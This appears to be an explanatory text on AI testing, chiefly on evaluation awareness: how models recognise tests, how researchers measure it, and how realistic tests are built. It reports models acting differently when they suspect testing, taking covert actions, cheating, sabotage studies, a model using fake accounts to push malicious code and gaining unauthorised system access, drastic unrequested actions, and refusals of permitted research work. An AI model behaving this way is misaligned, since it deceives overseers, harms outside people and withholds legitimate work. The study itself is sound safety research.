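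Hazard analysis relies on what the analysts know. San Francisco's dispatchers knew that Waymo's hotline had already failed once, so an analysis without them would have lacked useful evidence. The method also produces long lists of hazards but doesn't show how likely each one is, and developers still have to turn those hazards into tests or plans. Without that step, Smith's public warning about overwhelmed agents could not prevent a traffic jam.

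### Auditing without a checklist

In an open-ended audit, people or models read a sample of a system's behaviour and report anything that looks wrong, rather than checking for a fixed list of faults. OpenAI detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 through an automated audit of this kind, which is part of its replay of old conversations.

A fairly common fault will probably appear in even a small sample of replies, but the auditors may not recognise it. A single flattering reply may just seem friendly, and a shift towards flattery becomes obvious only when auditors compare how the old and new versions of the model reply to many of the same messages. Auditors should therefore look for changes between versions as well as for faults.

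Testers will also report many things that turn out to be harmless, so a developer needs a way to follow up vague findings. When GPT-4o's testers felt that something was off, OpenAI could have asked them for examples, looked for a pattern, and built a test to measure it in both versions of the model.

Auditors can find only failures that appear in their sample. Reading a year of Waymo's records from ordinary days would not have shown how the service behaves when a third of a city loses power.

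### Estimating how much is missing from the list

Developers can use the failures they have found to estimate how many further failures will be of kinds they have not yet seen. I. J. Good published this method, the Good-Turing estimate, in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

Suppose auditors read 100,000 conversations with a chatbot and find 40 failures, which they sort into types:

| Times the type occurred | Number of types | Failures |
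|---|---|---|
| Once | 15 | 15 |
| Twice | 5 | 10 |
| Five times | 3 | 15 |

If n is the number of failures and f₁ the number of types that occurred exactly once, the share of further failures that will be of new types is about

f₁ / n = 15 / 40 = 37.5%.

Of the 40 failures, 15 were the only one of their type, so each would have been a surprise if it had come last. The next failure should therefore have about a 15 in 40 chance of being a surprise.

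The auditors can also use the 40 failures they saw in 100,000 conversations to estimate how often new types of failure will occur. The estimate is about 15 in every 100,000 conversations, or around 150 a day at a million conversations a day.

With only 40 failures, the estimate is rough, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 16 to 59 per cent. It also depends on how the auditors define a type. If they classify five of the single failures as invented quotations, these become one type that occurred five times, and the estimate drops to 10 / 40 = 25 per cent. They should therefore set the sorting rules in advance.

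The estimate does not show what the missing failures are or how much harm they do. It also leaves out any failure that the auditors mistake for good behaviour. If they had counted flattering replies as successes, as the A/B tests of GPT-4o in effect did, the 40 failures would not include those replies.

Good-Turing estimation assumes that conditions stay the same and that failures occur independently, and a blackout breaks both assumptions. On ordinary days cars rarely wait long for an agent, so even a very long log of ordinary failures might contain no backlogs. If every type of failure in that log had occurred many times, the estimate would be close to zero, and the developer might conclude that the list of types was almost complete. In a blackout, a type missing from the list happens many times in a single evening, and these failures aren't independent because each car that joins the queue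 makes the next one wait longer.

A developer could count emergencies instead of single failures. But a developer that has had only three emergencies, each of a different kind, would estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind at 3 / 3, or 100 per cent. Three cases are far too few to take that number literally, but they give the developer no reason to expect the next emergency to resemble an earlier one. It therefore also needs precautions that don't depend on the cause, such as a practised way to clear its cars off the road quickly and enough people to answer the phone.

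## Models that can tell a test from real use

Every test described so far relies on the model behaving in the test as it would in real use. A fruit classifier gives the same answer to a picture whether it comes from a shop till or a test set. But a language model reads whole conversations, which often contain clues that somebody is testing it. If it acts on those clues, its test results may not apply to real use.

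Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 2 per cent of the conversations it takes to be real. It takes 90 per cent of test conversations for tests, and 5 per cent of real ones too. If it breaks the rule at rate a whenever it thinks it is in a test, the overall rates are

test: 0.90 × a + 0.10 × 2%

real use: 0.05 × a + 0.95 × 2%.

| Rate when the chatbot thinks it is in a test (a) | Test result | Rate in real use |
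|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.65% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4% | 3.8% | 2.1% |

A chatbot looks three times safer than it is if it behaves better in apparent tests, and almost twice as bad as it is if it behaves worse in them. Recognising tests doesn't affect the result if the chatbot's behaviour stays the same.

### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it, or its ability to tell tests from real use. Researchers study it in three main ways:

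- They show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. This measures an ability that the model may never use unless someone asks.
- They search the model's reasoning and answers for unprompted mentions of testing. This misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words.
- They add or remove signs of testing, keep the task the same, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

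Only a change of behaviour directly invalidates a test result. In the example, the 90 and 5 per cent come from recognition, but the test result is misleading only when a differs from 2 per cent.

The measures can give different results even for a single model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched six open-weight models for a pattern of internal activity that separates test prompts from real ones. They derived the pattern from 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an evaluator. In every model, the pattern separated real chats from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to the honesty test showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the strength of the pattern hardly predicted which answers did.

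Part of that separation may come from differences in style and subject between the chats and the honesty questions, rather than from their purpose. However, several models mentioned testing more often when the researchers artificially strengthened the test side of the pattern, so the pattern has some connection with what the models write. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that open models' detection of tests and their behaviour in them can diverge substantially.

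### How well models recognise tests

OpenAI measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in its work on replaying old conversations. Williams and colleagues compared real conversations with several conventional tests, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench, a mathematics competition and alignment tests. An alignment test checks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, often by giving it a chance to do something else unnoticed. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged the transcripts.

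| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, when asked, labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| GPT-5.2 mentions an alignment test unprompted | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| GPT-5.2 reasons about how someone will check its work | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The judge mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

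Replayed conversations gave rates within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures. The judge therefore labelled at most about 14 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests. The comparison favoured replay because GPT-5.2 was answering messages from its own past conversations rather than an older model's.

Models can detect conventional tests almost perfectly, but they are less accurate on some mixes of transcripts. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge them. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. Each company's newest model outperformed its older ones. These AUROCs are lower than OpenAI's results would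 suggest, probably because 145 of the real transcripts show agents at work, mostly on code, and such sessions can look more like tests than ordinary chats do.

Whether a model identifies a transcript as a test can depend on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind transcripts from a small version of SWE-bench, at most 5 per cent of its answers indicated a test. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, more than 89 per cent did. Both answers are defensible, because the benchmark's tasks began as real bug reports. A set of questions that works well for one model may work badly for another, so Li and colleagues choose the questions separately for each model.

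The choice of real transcripts can also bias comparisons between judges. In one experiment, all the judges rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, whichever company had built the judge. Which model appeared in the transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, enough to change which judge appears most aware. Evaluators can reduce the bias by taking real transcripts from the same family of models as the judge.

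Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what a model would notice without being asked. This assumes the model answers their questions honestly, which they have not tested.

### Ordinary tasks and high-stakes tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to find out which parts of a test let a model recognize it as a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model runs the test for another. The first model plays the user and makes up the results of any commands the tested model issues.

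Petri's invented tools and replies can be unconvincing, so AISI built an environment that imitates Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. It then separated the effect of the environment from that of the task:

1. Researchers collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code for their own work.
2. A language model summarised the task in each record.
3. The researchers ran the same tasks in the test environment.
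4. They showed models a real transcript and a test transcript, and asked which was the test.

Most of the models scored below the 50 per cent accuracy that guessing would give, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, reached 62 per cent. On ordinary tasks, the models could therefore barely tell the environment from real use.

The sabotage scenarios still stood out from the real transcripts. The explanations that models generated often described the situation as more sensitive than the everyday work in those transcripts. More realistic tools can't remove that clue, because a test of behaviour in high-stakes work has to involve high stakes.

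Souly and colleagues argue that such a test can still be representative. If a real request of the same kind would make the model equally suspicious, its behaviour in the test should match its behaviour in use. In the chatbot example, the 90 and 5 per cent figures would become equal, and so would the two failure rates. Developers have few real cases to compare, though, because they probably don't yet give models much of this work.

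AISI also counted how often each model said, unprompted, that it might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 per cent of cases when it could reason before answering and 26.5 per cent when it couldn't. The figures for the early Opus 4.5 were 17.1 and 12.7 per cent. GPT-5 never did so, but AISI could not read its reasoning. Many of the mentions had no visible effect on the model, which continued the task and later reasoned as though it were real.

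None of the four models sabotaged the research, as far as AISI could tell. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with it, however, and AISI saw two similar refusals in its own work. In one, Sonnet 4.5 refused to format text for the study because the research involved deception. These are only anecdotes, but they are evidence that the models also refuse outside tests. AISI has no similar evidence from real use that the models don't sabotage research.

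Counts of how often models mention testing unprompted may become a less reliable measure of their awareness of it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If models put less of their reasoning into words, they could mention testing less often without being any less aware of it.

### Making tests more realistic

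Tests of language models, like driving simulators, can differ from real use, but a language model may notice the differences. Testers can start by giving the model that runs the test real material, such as a product's tool definitions and its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). Otherwise, that model has to invent this material, and may include a tool so well suited to misbehaviour that it looks like part of a test.

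Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, went further and ran each tested model inside its developer's actual product. Claude models ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's equivalent. Each product supplied its usual instructions, tools and reminders. The testers intercepted the messages between the product and the model to keep control of what the model saw.

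Another method, critique refinement, makes the simulated user's messages and tool outputs more realistic. Before each step, the model running the test drafts several versions of the next message or output. A copy of the tested model criticises the drafts and picks the one most like real use. This takes more computing and gives the tested model some influence over its own test.

The researchers measured realism by showing the tested model one transcript from a test and one from real use, then asking which was more realistic. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model chose the test transcript. If it could not tell the two apart, the share would be 50 per cent.

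| Tested model | Coding tests: simulated product | Coding tests: actual product | General tests: ordinary Petri | General tests: with critique refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% | 14% | 23% |

Using the actual product helped most in tests of Sonnet 4.6. Among the other models, only GPT-5.5 showed a statistically significant gain, and it was small. In the coding tests, combining the actual product with critique refinement worked better than either method alone, but GPT-5.5 still chose the test only 9 per cent of the time. Critique refinement reduced unprompted mentions of testing, but using the actual product did not.

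These tests mostly involved high-stakes situations, which stand out anyway, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also recreated 50 ordinary coding tasks from real sessions and compared each with the original. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the test was chosen less than 20 per cent of the time when either method was used alone. AISI's near-success on ordinary tasks in April therefore doesn't seem to extend to these newer models, although the two studies used different records and comparisons.

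Making a test more realistic can also make it less suited to its purpose. A tester who wants to know whether a model will help hide a fraud has to mention the fraud at some point, but the most natural next message may be about something else. Critique refinement made the tests follow their instructions less closely, especially for GPT-5.5, where the average score on this measure fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1.

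Testers could instead use the same amount of computing to run longer tests with more attempts. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that this provoked more worrying behaviour than critique refinement but produced less realistic transcripts. They recommend it for finding as many faults as possible in current models, which they think rarely adapt their behaviour to tests. Realism matters more when a developer wants to rely on a good result.

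In the more realistic tests, Sonnet 4.6 was more willing to go along with harmful requests when they came up gradually in routine work. It had refused the blunt requests in the original tests. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic tests. Much of its bad behaviour in the original tests had been drastic action that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator when it found wrongdoing and could not reach anyone in charge. Those circumstances did not arise together in the realistic tests, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with the people it was working for.

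These changes don't measure evaluation awareness, because the models received different requests. The same problem affects a result for Gemini agents from Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, which Ahlqvist and colleagues cite. Sabotage fell almost to zero when the environment became more realistic and the testers nudged the agents less. The original tests may have exaggerated the risk because they were artificial, because they encouraged sabotage, or both.

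Testers can avoid inventing most of a conversation by adding a test request to a real one. Ivanov and Africa's LURE method replays a recorded session with an agent and puts the test at the end. For example, an agent might see an hour of real work on a company's payment page, followed by an invented request to delete the records of a failed security check. Everything before the last message is real, so the test is nearly as realistic as ordinary use. But the last message can still seem out of place, and testers must supply believable results for the commands the agent runs next.

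OpenAI's replays avoid even that invented message, but they contain only situations users have already brought up. So a developer that wants to test how a model behaves with access to a power station's controls will probably find no such conversation to replay.

### How much recognition changes behaviour

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The talk reports that covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed passages about being tested, and less common when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. The effect was statistically clear but far from total. The speaker suggests that the model may have had several considerations in mind, or may still have recognised the test after the passages were deleted.

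A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) compared two Claude models on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening sentence in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent.

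peralice calls the result very tentative. It comes from a single artificial task, chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect. The added sentence may also have worked as a warning to behave well, which is different from the model recognising a test by itself. Still, two closely related models reacted so differently that evidence about one model's sensitivity to tests is a poor guide to the next.

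A model that recognises a test may still behave badly in it. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark mentioned testing unprompted more than any model it had examined before. Muse Spark referred to Apollo by name in its reasoning and described scenarios as traps, but still took covert actions in the tests.

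Evaluators disagree about what to do with such results. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often. Anthropic continues to draw conclusions from its tests but allows for some error. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

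Anthropic also tried to measure whether Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested affected its choices. Investigators used tools that interpret the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

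cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the percentage gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. One affected choice might be to refuse a harmful request that the model would otherwise have accepted, and another might be to add a remark that the situation looks artificial. The first would make a safety test misleading, while the second might make no difference to its result. A reader of the 43 per cent figure can't tell how often either happened.

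The same uncertainty surrounds a serious incident at AISI. In a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

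Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of the test. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, while one from awareness may disappear when the model sees no sign of a test. Getting the same result again would not settle the question, because it would be consistent with both explanations. Evaluators would have to vary the signs of testing while keeping the task the same, or compare the results with monitored real use.

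A model may also behave worse in a test because it treats the scenario as fictional. Breaking into a simulated company harms nobody, and in a cybersecurity exercise it is often the assigned task. Li and colleagues therefore warn that evaluation awareness can make a model look either better or worse than it is. A developer who sees bad behaviour in an obviously artificial test can't assume the model would do the same to a real customer.

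The behaviour also matters after deployment, because a model can mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Such errors are rare, but ordinary use can look artificial too. OpenAI's judge classified 5.38 per cent of GPT-5.2's real conversations as tests. A model that is less careful when it suspects a test could therefore be less careful with some real users.
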